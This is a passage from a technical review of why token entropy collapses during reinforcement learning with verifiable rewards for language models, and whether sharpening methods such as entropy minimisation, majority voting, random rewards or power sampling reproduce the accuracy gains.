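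The indicators mark the tokens beyond each limit, and $u_a$ is how much more surprising token $a$ is than the average at its position. The full formula also weights each position by how often it comes up in training. The first part is Cui and colleagues' covariance. The signs of the other two depend on which tokens reach the limits. If these are mostly unlikely tokens, $u$ is positive, so clip-low raises entropy by limiting the penalties on rare tokens, and clip-high lowers it by limiting their rewards.

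Rare tokens seem to reach the clipping limits most often. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted the clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most involved low-probability tokens.

Park and colleagues prove the signs only for positions where one token dominates. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, their condition requires that token to have a probability of at least 98.7%. In a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the share of positions with a token at 99% or above rose from 63% before training to 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but not the uncertain ones that account for most of the entropy, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

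### Training on random rewards

The cleanest of these experiments removes the learning signal by making rewards random. The advantage is then unrelated to the token and averages zero, so the first part of the formula is zero and only clipping can change entropy.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way, with three random seeds. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit lowered it. With both limits at the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Random rewards also reduced entropy in Llama and Olmo models. Entropy stayed roughly constant when the team started from a model with random weights, whose token probabilities are nearly uniform. This would be expected if the effect depends on dominant tokens.

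A second test used real rewards and AdamW, the optimiser people use in practice. The team gave a 3-billion-parameter model one update, made four copies of it and the optimiser's internal state, and applied a second update to each copy with no clipping, clip-low only, clip-high only or both. Clip-low raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and clip-high lowered it by about 0.0015. The test covers only one pair of updates on one model, but it confirms the direction of both effects in a real network with shared parameters.

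Standard clipping can therefore cause an entropy collapse even when there is nothing to learn.

### Entropy also falls without clipping

However, clipping is only part of the cause. With the upper clipping limit removed and the lower one kept, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the suppression of incorrect reasoning.

Stronger evidence comes from training with one update per batch, where clipping never acts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this "strict on-policy" version of GRPO with the ordinary version, which took eight updates per batch. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy started at about 0.25 nats in both versions, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

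*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Renren Jin and colleagues, has the widest set of comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems in 19 ways, ten of which are shown in the table. Scores are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. They measured the starting entropy on training prompts.

| Training | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
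|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, two updates | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO, four updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Upper limit loosened to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower limit loosened to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Lower limit tightened to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| Entropy controller | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
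| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

Both causes are visible here. Entropy fell by two thirds with a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect, and extra updates lowered it much further. With clip-higher, extra updates made entropy rise faster, so more updates amplify whichever way the recipe already moves entropy.

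How far entropy falls also depends on how varied the training problems are. Jin and colleagues built subsets of equal size, some chosen at random and others from clusters of similar problems. Entropy generally ended lower on the clustered subsets, and it fell further as the subsets shrank. Still, a model trained on only 616 clustered problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set.

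### What later theory corrects

According to the covariance theorem, entropy falls when likely tokens have higher advantages than unlikely ones. This explains the part of the fall that does not come from clipping. Two later papers revise this explanation at the level of single tokens.

Wang and colleagues, the 2026 team whose closed-form expression for a single logit appeared earlier, point out that a GRPO update never moves one logit alone. Rewarding token $k$ raises its own logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. With $S_i=\pi_i(H+\log\pi_i)$, the entropy change becomes

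$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\Big(S_k-\sum_i\pi_iS_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ combines the learning rate, the probability ratio and the advantage. What counts is whether the token's score is above the average score at its position, not whether it is above zero. For the earlier example with three tokens, the values are:

| Rewarded token | Probability | Entropy change, as a multiple of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
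| First | 0.7 | −0.141 |
| Second | 0.2 | +0.332 |
| Third | 0.1 | +0.321 |

Wang and colleagues prove that these changes, weighted by how often the model samples each token, add up to zero whenever the samples come from the current policy. Rewarding sampled tokens therefore doesn't have to sharpen the distribution, although a common intuition, which Jin and colleagues also use, holds that it must because most sampled tokens are likely ones. Likely tokens lower entropy more often, but rare ones raise it by enough to cancel the effect. Entropy changes overall only if reward correlates with probability, or if something outside this calculation, such as clipping, changes it. Wang and colleagues report that the score reliably indicates whether entropy rises or falls in their experiments, and that removing tokens with extreme scores from the gradient stabilises entropy.

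Hao and colleagues object to the way Cui and colleagues apply the theorem. Comparing each sampled token with the average of the whole batch, they argue, amounts to assuming that entropy is uniform across prompts. Hao and colleagues' own estimate uses the entropy at the token's position:

$$\Omega(s)=-\frac{\eta}{L}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb 1_{\text{unclipped}}\,A}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\pi_\theta(1-\pi_\theta)\big(\log\pi_\theta+H(s)\big)\right]$$

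Here $L$ is the total number of tokens in the group and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled them. They tested the two estimates against the entropy changes measured during GRPO training of three Qwen models. The rank correlation with the measured change was 0.61 to 0.72 for their estimate and 0.04 to 0.08 for the batch covariance.

This is a serious problem for using the batch covariance to pick out the tokens responsible, as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov do. It does not refute the theorem, which passed Yu and colleagues' test when they supplied the actual logit changes. Hao and colleagues' formula is also approximate. It includes the change in each token's own logit but omits the accompanying fall in the others, so it does not preserve the exact balance that Wang and colleagues found.

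### Balancing the two flows

Xu and colleagues adapt this formula to estimate whether each token's update raises or lowers entropy. They add up the two groups separately, giving $P$ for the increases and $N$ for the size of the decreases. Their method, OPEFO, then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, with

$$\lambda=\frac{N-P}{N+P}$$

If the decreases add up to 1.2 and the increases to 0.8, then $\lambda=0.2$ and both become 0.96.

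Entropy stayed much steadier with OPEFO than with clip-higher or an entropy bonus. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OPEFO's average accuracy over six benchmarks was 52.4%, compared with 50.1% for strict on-policy GRPO and 45.5% for ordinary GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, the figures were 51.9%, 50.1% and 44.8%.

The average value of $\lambda$ over training was only about 0.001, so the decreases exceeded the increases by roughly 0.2%. Over a whole run, a collapse seems to come from a very small surplus of decreases, though Xu and colleagues' description of the flow as severely imbalanced may be true of the first 50 steps. The small surplus fits the near-cancellation in Wang and colleagues' analysis and helps explain why so many different small changes to the recipe can stop the fall in entropy.

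It also makes the adjustment hard to get right with a constant. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.001 gave 49.8%, no better than strict on-policy training. (The paper's own ablation shows an improvement, but its baseline row repeats the figures for ordinary GRPO.)

### Rewarding right answers or penalising wrong ones

Several teams have asked whether the reward for correct responses or the penalty for wrong ones reduces entropy. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems, with a reward of +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. One version learned only from correct responses and another only from wrong ones.

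On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy dropped quickly in the positive-only run and stayed close to the base model's level in the negative-only run, with GRPO in between. The positive-only model beat the base model at pass@1 but fell behind it beyond $k=8$. The negative-only model never trained on a correct response, but its pass@1 was close to GRPO's, and it matched or beat the base model at $k=256$.

Zhu and colleagues explain this through the gradient. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the probability of every other token, including good alternatives. Penalising a sampled token shifts probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were, which preserves the model's existing preferences among them.

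That describes a single update correctly, but it cannot be the full explanation, because on average the two objectives are the same. The negative-only loss is the total probability of wrong responses, and the positive-only loss is minus the total probability of correct ones:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{negative}}=\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1-\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1+\mathcal L_{\text{positive}}$$

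They differ by a constant, so their exact gradients are identical. The runs must differ because training departs from the exact average, for instance by using small samples, dividing by response length, or making several updates on one batch.

Clipping could plausibly explain the difference in entropy. A positive-only run can be clipped only at the upper limit, which lowers entropy, while a negative-only run can be clipped only at the lower limit, which raises it. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into smaller ones for successive updates, so clipping could have affected their runs if they kept it on. Repeating both runs with one update per batch would test this.

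Hao and colleagues reproduced the contrast, whatever its cause, and so did Jin and colleagues, who measured final entropies of 0.015 and 0.884 nats (the last two rows of the table above). In Jin and colleagues' experiment, negative-only training kept token entropy high everywhere but preserved coverage only on the kind of problem used in training. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, its average pass@64 was 44.3%, compared with 55.3% for the base model. Its average accuracy was also about 2 points below GRPO's.

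### Tokens the model has already mastered

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, attribute the fall in entropy more narrowly to tokens that the model already assigns a probability of at least 0.99 and that appear in correct responses. They argue that rewarding these tokens further only sharpens the distribution.

They tested this on Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, with outputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They set all probability ratios to 1, so nothing was clipped. Entropy fell gradually in ordinary training and rose steadily when they removed the mastered tokens from the gradient. Since a steady rise is also undesirable, their final method removes these tokens only from responses whose average entropy is below 0.2 nats. This kept entropy near 0.2 nats, and the largest model scored 82.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 78.6% when no tokens were removed and 70.9% before RL.

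The mask can control entropy, but that doesn't establish what made entropy fall. When a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, rewarding the likely one lowers entropy by $0.0009\alpha$ in Wang and colleagues' formula, and rewarding the rare one raises it by $0.090\alpha$. The increase is 99 times as large but happens one ninety-ninth as often, so the two effects cancel on average if rewards are random. Masking removes the likely token from the gradient, which leaves only the increase from the rare one. Entropy would then rise even if rewards were random and mastered tokens had played no part in the original fall.

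A result from Jin and colleagues also suggests that the choice of tokens is not critical. When they removed a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages from the gradient, entropy ended at 0.058 nats instead of 0.018, and average accuracy was 44.9%, about the same as with Clip-Cov.

### Accuracy at steady entropy

The most direct test of whether accuracy requires a fall in entropy is to prevent the fall. Jin and colleagues did this with an entropy bonus whose weight increases by a fixed step whenever entropy is below its starting level and decreases otherwise. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and overtook the run without a bonus, which had levelled off early.

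The final figures conflict badly with a fixed exponential curve. A curve of Cui and colleagues' form, drawn through the untrained model (20.4% at 0.37 nats) and the GRPO model with four updates (45.0% at 0.018 nats), gives 25% at 0.309 nats, where the controlled run ended. That run scored 45.4%. The curve is drawn through only two points rather than properly fitted, but the gap of 20 percentage points is far too large for that to explain.

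The other runs show the same pattern. Across all 19 versions, entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.884 nats, a factor of about 60, while average accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Low entropy did not prevent good single-attempt accuracy. A run that ended at 0.017 nats had one of the two best averages, 45.5%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, entropy collapsed almost to zero under strict on-policy GRPO, which still slightly outperformed clip-higher on both models. Its pass@32 on AIME 2024 was also higher, at 61.3% versus 57.7%.

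Entropy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and the relationship changes with the task. Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance:

| Benchmark | Entropy and average accuracy | Entropy and pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
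| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

In mathematics, higher entropy goes with better pass@64 but has no consistent relationship with average accuracy. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 combinations of clipping limits on a 3-billion-parameter model, where entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but not clearly with average accuracy. When they removed the upper clipping limit on a 7-billion-parameter model, average pass@32 rose from 53.5% to 58.5% and average accuracy stayed about the same. A model that loses entropy seems to lose mainly coverage, at least within the domain it was trained on.

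The model also loses calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO, both had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed. A bonus for low entropy made this worse, and a bonus for high entropy reduced it. If probability is less closely related to correctness, the covariance that drives entropy down should shrink, which may partly explain why entropy falls more slowly later in training.

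Some evidence still supports a trade-off on the training problems. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the two versions of GRPO had the lowest entropy and the highest training reward. Jin and colleagues found that extra updates raised training reward but improved average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by less than a point. Part of what a model gains from lower entropy may be a better fit to problems it has already seen.

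On balance, accuracy still rises when average entropy is held roughly level. The exponential law can still help forecast the rest of a run, but the accuracy it predicts at zero entropy is not a limit on what the model could learn from the same data, because a different training recipe can match that run's accuracy with far more entropy left.

This is not conclusive, for two reasons. First, the controlled run lost entropy early on, before the bonus restored it, so a temporary fall may have been necessary. Second, the controller acts on policy entropy, which is an average over positions. That average could stay level while the model becomes nearly certain at the few positions that decide the answer, if the bonus adds harmless variety in wording elsewhere.

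### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect, and compare three versions of the same run. The first would let entropy fall. The second would hold it at its starting level from the first step. The third would let average entropy fall but keep it constant at positions where the choice of token changes the chance of success. One can estimate that change by sampling many continuations from each alternative token.

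All three would need to use the same problems, learning rate and number of updates, and to be run with several random seeds on at least one model family besides Qwen. The comparison should record accuracy, pass@k, the number of distinct correct solutions and the entropy of the final answer.

If reward can rise only when entropy falls, the second version should stay near its starting accuracy. If it matches the first, the fall in entropy is a side effect of the training recipe. The third version tests the objection about averages. If it alone fails to improve, accuracy depends on losing entropy, but only at the positions that decide the answer.

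## Whether sharpening without a correctness signal gives the same gains

Accuracy can rise while entropy stays level, so most of the gain doesn't seem to require a lasting drop in entropy, though such a drop could still be enough to produce it. If RL only sharpens the base model, then sharpening it without checking any answers should work just as well. Researchers have tried this in four ways: rewarding low entropy, rewarding agreement with the majority answer, giving random or wrong rewards, and sampling from a sharpened distribution with no training.

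### What sharpening does to answers and responses

Suppose a model gives three answers to a problem, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Accuracy on this problem rises from 50% to 87% if the most likely answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second most likely is correct. A reward based on checking the answer could raise accuracy in both cases.

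Sharpening can raise average accuracy even if the likeliest answer is wrong on most problems, because accuracy rises by 37 points when that answer is correct and falls by only 19 when the answer with probability 0.3 is correct. If one of these two answers is always correct, the average rises as long as the likeliest answer is correct on more than 34% of problems. A higher average therefore doesn't show that the model has improved on problems it usually gets wrong.

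Sharpening whole responses also differs from lowering the temperature at each token, as Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove. Raising the probability $p(y)$ of every complete response to the power $\alpha$ gives what they call the power distribution. The two methods weight the next token $y_t$ as follows:

$$p_{\text{power}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\propto\sum_{y_{>t}}p(y)^{\alpha},\qquad p_{\text{temp}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\propto\Big(\sum_{y_{>t}}p(y)\Big)^{\alpha}$$

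Suppose that token A always leads to the same response, which has probability 0.4, and that token B leads to two responses, each with probability 0.3. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ and B a weight of $0.6^4$, so A is picked 16% of the time. The power distribution with $\alpha=4$ gives A the same weight but B a weight of $2\times0.3^4$, so A is picked 61% of the time. The power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely responses, while a low temperature favours tokens with a high total probability.

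Sharpening responses also does not always favour the most common answer. If a model reaches one answer through a single response with probability 0.2, and another through ten responses with probability 0.05 each, a majority vote will usually pick the second answer. The power distribution instead gives the first answer 96% of their combined probability.

### Rewarding low entropy

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models using RL with low entropy as the only reward. One version rewarded responses with high log-probability, and another rewarded responses with low token entropy. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, this training matched or beat GRPO and RLOO on most mathematics and coding tasks, although those two methods used 60,000 labelled examples.

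*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports a similar result with semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning of a response instead of its wording. Minimising it without labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

Entropy minimisation barely improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three forms tested raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 19.6% to between 19.9% and 20.5%, while RLOO reached 25.6% with the same training data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether it is right. Entropy minimisation also made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task about identifying what a particular person values, where accuracy went from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

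In one of their results that goes against this pattern, lowering the temperature wherever entropy was high, with no training, raised the same Llama model's average score from 19.6% to 23.1%. But greedy decoding, which is the limit of this kind of sharpening because it always picks the most likely token, left the average at 19.6%. Each score comes from a single response per problem, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

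Entropy minimisation can also go too far. The training objective adds a KL penalty to the entropy reward, and for whole responses it rearranges to

$$-H(\pi)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=(\beta-1)H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

If $\beta$ is above 1, the best policy is the power distribution with $\alpha=\beta/(\beta-1)$, so $\beta=4/3$ gives the fourth power. If $\beta$ is positive but no more than 1, the best policy always produces the base model's most likely response. KL coefficients in RL are usually far below 1, so entropy minimisation has to stop long before it reaches its optimum. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses only about ten gradient steps.

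### Rewarding the majority answer

In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues have a model answer each unlabelled test question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and apply GRPO as usual. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the most likely answer wins a vote among 64 samples about 96% of the time. Rewarding agreement with the vote can therefore sharpen the model a great deal.

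A majority vote still contains some information about correctness. When the most common answer is right, the model gets the same reward that a checker would give. Majority voting is better described as a checker that makes mistakes on the problems that are hardest for the model.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the method on ten models. It did about as well as training with true answers on the Qwen2.5 models, but often brought no gain on Llama and OLMo models.

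When the vote changes as the model trains, mistakes can reinforce themselves, and a model that always gave the same wrong answer would earn full reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and then gets a larger share of the next vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority, which it can lose during training.

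*Tool Verification* has a tool check answers before the vote, which restores part of the correctness signal. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead objects that a vote discards too much, since a rare answer gets no reward however good its reasoning is.

Majority voting can still be useful after ordinary RL. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), a Qwen3-8B model did best on every mathematics benchmark when it trained first on tasks selected for relevance to the test, and then on its own majority answers.

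### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the checker with several rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. The random reward was a coin toss. The format reward went to any response with a boxed answer. For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only the problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer.

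All of these raised accuracy on MATH-500 from a starting score of 49.4%, but that score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raises the untrained model's accuracy by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. The last column of the table measures each gain from 68.8%.

| Reward | Accuracy after training (%) | Gain over default prompt | Gain over placeholder prompt |
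|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 9.7 |
| Majority answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 7.7 |
| Wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 4.7 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −5.6 |

This comparison is rough, because the trained models used the default prompt and might also have done better with another one. But it suggests that a different prompt alone could have given the base model most of the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same objection to several papers of this kind, arguing that a model trained with RL should at least beat its base model with a good prompt, which requires no training.

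Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers helps because many of them are close to the right ones and come from mostly sound reasoning.

These rewards most visibly amplified the model's habit of writing Python code. The untrained model wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way of running it. Its answers were right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% of the time when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

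To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python," without training them further. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half the gain from training with correct answers. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 22 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since neither is good at reasoning in code. Amplifying a habit improves accuracy only if the habit leads to correct answers, which helps explain why spurious rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo.

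### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du's experiment is the most direct test, because it sharpens the base model's output distribution without changing its weights. Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require summing over every possible response, so they sample from it approximately with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm.

The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the current text $y$ with the rewritten text $y'$ with probability

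$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of producing $y'$ by rewriting $y$. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model adds another block and the process repeats. The algorithm never checks an answer. It only compares how probable the texts are.

Karan and Du used $\alpha=4$ and compared the results with models that had trained with GRPO on the MATH dataset (scores in per cent):

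| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
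| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval (code) | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA (science) | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling comes within 4 points of GRPO for both Qwen models. It does better than GRPO in programming, but the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. The Phi results are weak evidence on whether sharpening can replace RL, because GRPO hardly improved that model in mathematics and made it worse at programming.

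Lowering the temperature alone produces more than half of the improvement on MATH-500 for both Qwen models, so ordinary sampling is another weak baseline. Power sampling scores about 6 to 8 points higher than lowering the temperature alone.

Karan and Du also found that power sampling had higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH-500 for every $k$ above 1, and stayed above the base model until the two converged at large $k$. This suggests that sharpening doesn't have to reduce coverage the way RL often does. But power sampling takes more computation, generating almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500.

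*Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution with a different algorithm. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler and matched or exceeded its performance in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clusters of high-entropy tokens, which fits the forking-token view.

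### A replication on newer models and harder problems

Power sampling did much less well in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), which compared it with RL on Qwen3 and Llama models. The comparison used the original settings for $\alpha$ and the number of rewriting attempts, and allowed every method 8,192 tokens. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which makes it a stronger baseline than in the original paper. Scores are in per cent.

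| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
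| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH-500, including on Llama, but RL scored about 10 points higher. On AIME, power sampling beat greedy decoding in only one comparison, by less than half a point. The greedy scores are noisy because they come from one run on 30 problems, but RL beat power sampling by 6 to 14 points in every AIME comparison.

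The replication also casts doubt on the claim about coverage. With eight responses per problem, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 400 of the MATH-500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling solved two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and missed ten that ordinary sampling solved. Power sampling was more accurate mostly because it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

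The poor AIME results may be partly due to the algorithm rather than to the idea of sampling from the power distribution. Ten attempts per block might be too few to approximate that distribution over thousands of tokens. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A better algorithm might not fix the repetition, because repetitive text is very predictable and a method that favours probable text could also favour repetition.

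### The contamination dispute

Many of the strongest results for sharpening come from Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, and these models may have seen the test problems during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

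If the model has memorised the answers, sharpening could raise its score just by making it recite them more reliably. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse.

The first experiment is strong evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated for Qwen2.5, but the second is weaker evidence that contamination explains the gains from spurious rewards. Long calculations with exact decimal answers offer few alternative approaches, so random rewards might fail on them even if they can amplify a useful habit on ordinary word problems. The team also didn't test majority voting or entropy minimisation on the new problems.

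*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorisation shortcuts in particular layers of Qwen. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

Defenders of these results have several replies to the objection that the gains come from contamination. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which simple recall of answers can't explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that its own training data isn't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, although the evidence of contamination concerns the test problems. The best reply is in *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, which reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding on a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated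 data. Memorised test answers therefore can't explain all the gains from entropy minimisation, but this doesn't show that random rewards would work on such a model.

### How much sharpening reproduces and what checking adds

The next table shows the share of RL's gain that each method reproduced. For the reward experiments, the weaker baseline is the default prompt and the stronger one is the placeholder prompt. For Karan and Du, the weaker baseline is ordinary sampling and the stronger one is low-temperature sampling. For Zhang and colleagues, the stronger baseline is sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

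| Method | Model | Benchmark | Share, weaker baseline | Share, stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 93% | 79% |
| Random reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 74% | 21% |
| Power sampling | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 87% | 61% |
| Power sampling | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 86% | 70% |
| Power sampling | Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | | 18% |
| Power sampling | Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | | 19% |
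| Power sampling | Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | | 27% |
| Entropy minimisation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Five mathematics benchmarks | 5–16% | |

Sharpening by majority voting or power sampling can reproduce most of RL's gain for Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, even against a fairer baseline. For the other models, sharpening reproduces about a quarter of the gain or less. On AIME, power sampling does not reliably improve on greedy decoding. The RL runs also differ in data and length, so these shares are only roughly comparable, but I don't think those differences alone explain such a large contrast.

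A checked reward seems to matter most when the model's most likely answer is wrong or its usual approach is poor. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards based on the true answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which came out after all the models' training data was collected. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. For the OLMo models, only rewards based on the true answers brought significant gains.

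With random or wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more and more code. With rewards based on true answers, its use of code rose at first, then fell as its solutions in ordinary language became more accurate. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewards based on true answers still helped. A correctness signal can therefore improve an approach that the model uses less often, whereas sharpening mostly strengthens the one it already prefers.

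## Where in a response the changes that matter lie

Wang and colleagues found that a model can learn about as well from the most uncertain fifth of its tokens as from all of them, but their experiment does not show where the trained model behaves differently. That requires comparing the models before and after RL at each position. If the forking-token view is right, they should differ mostly where the base model was uncertain.

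### Comparing two models position by position

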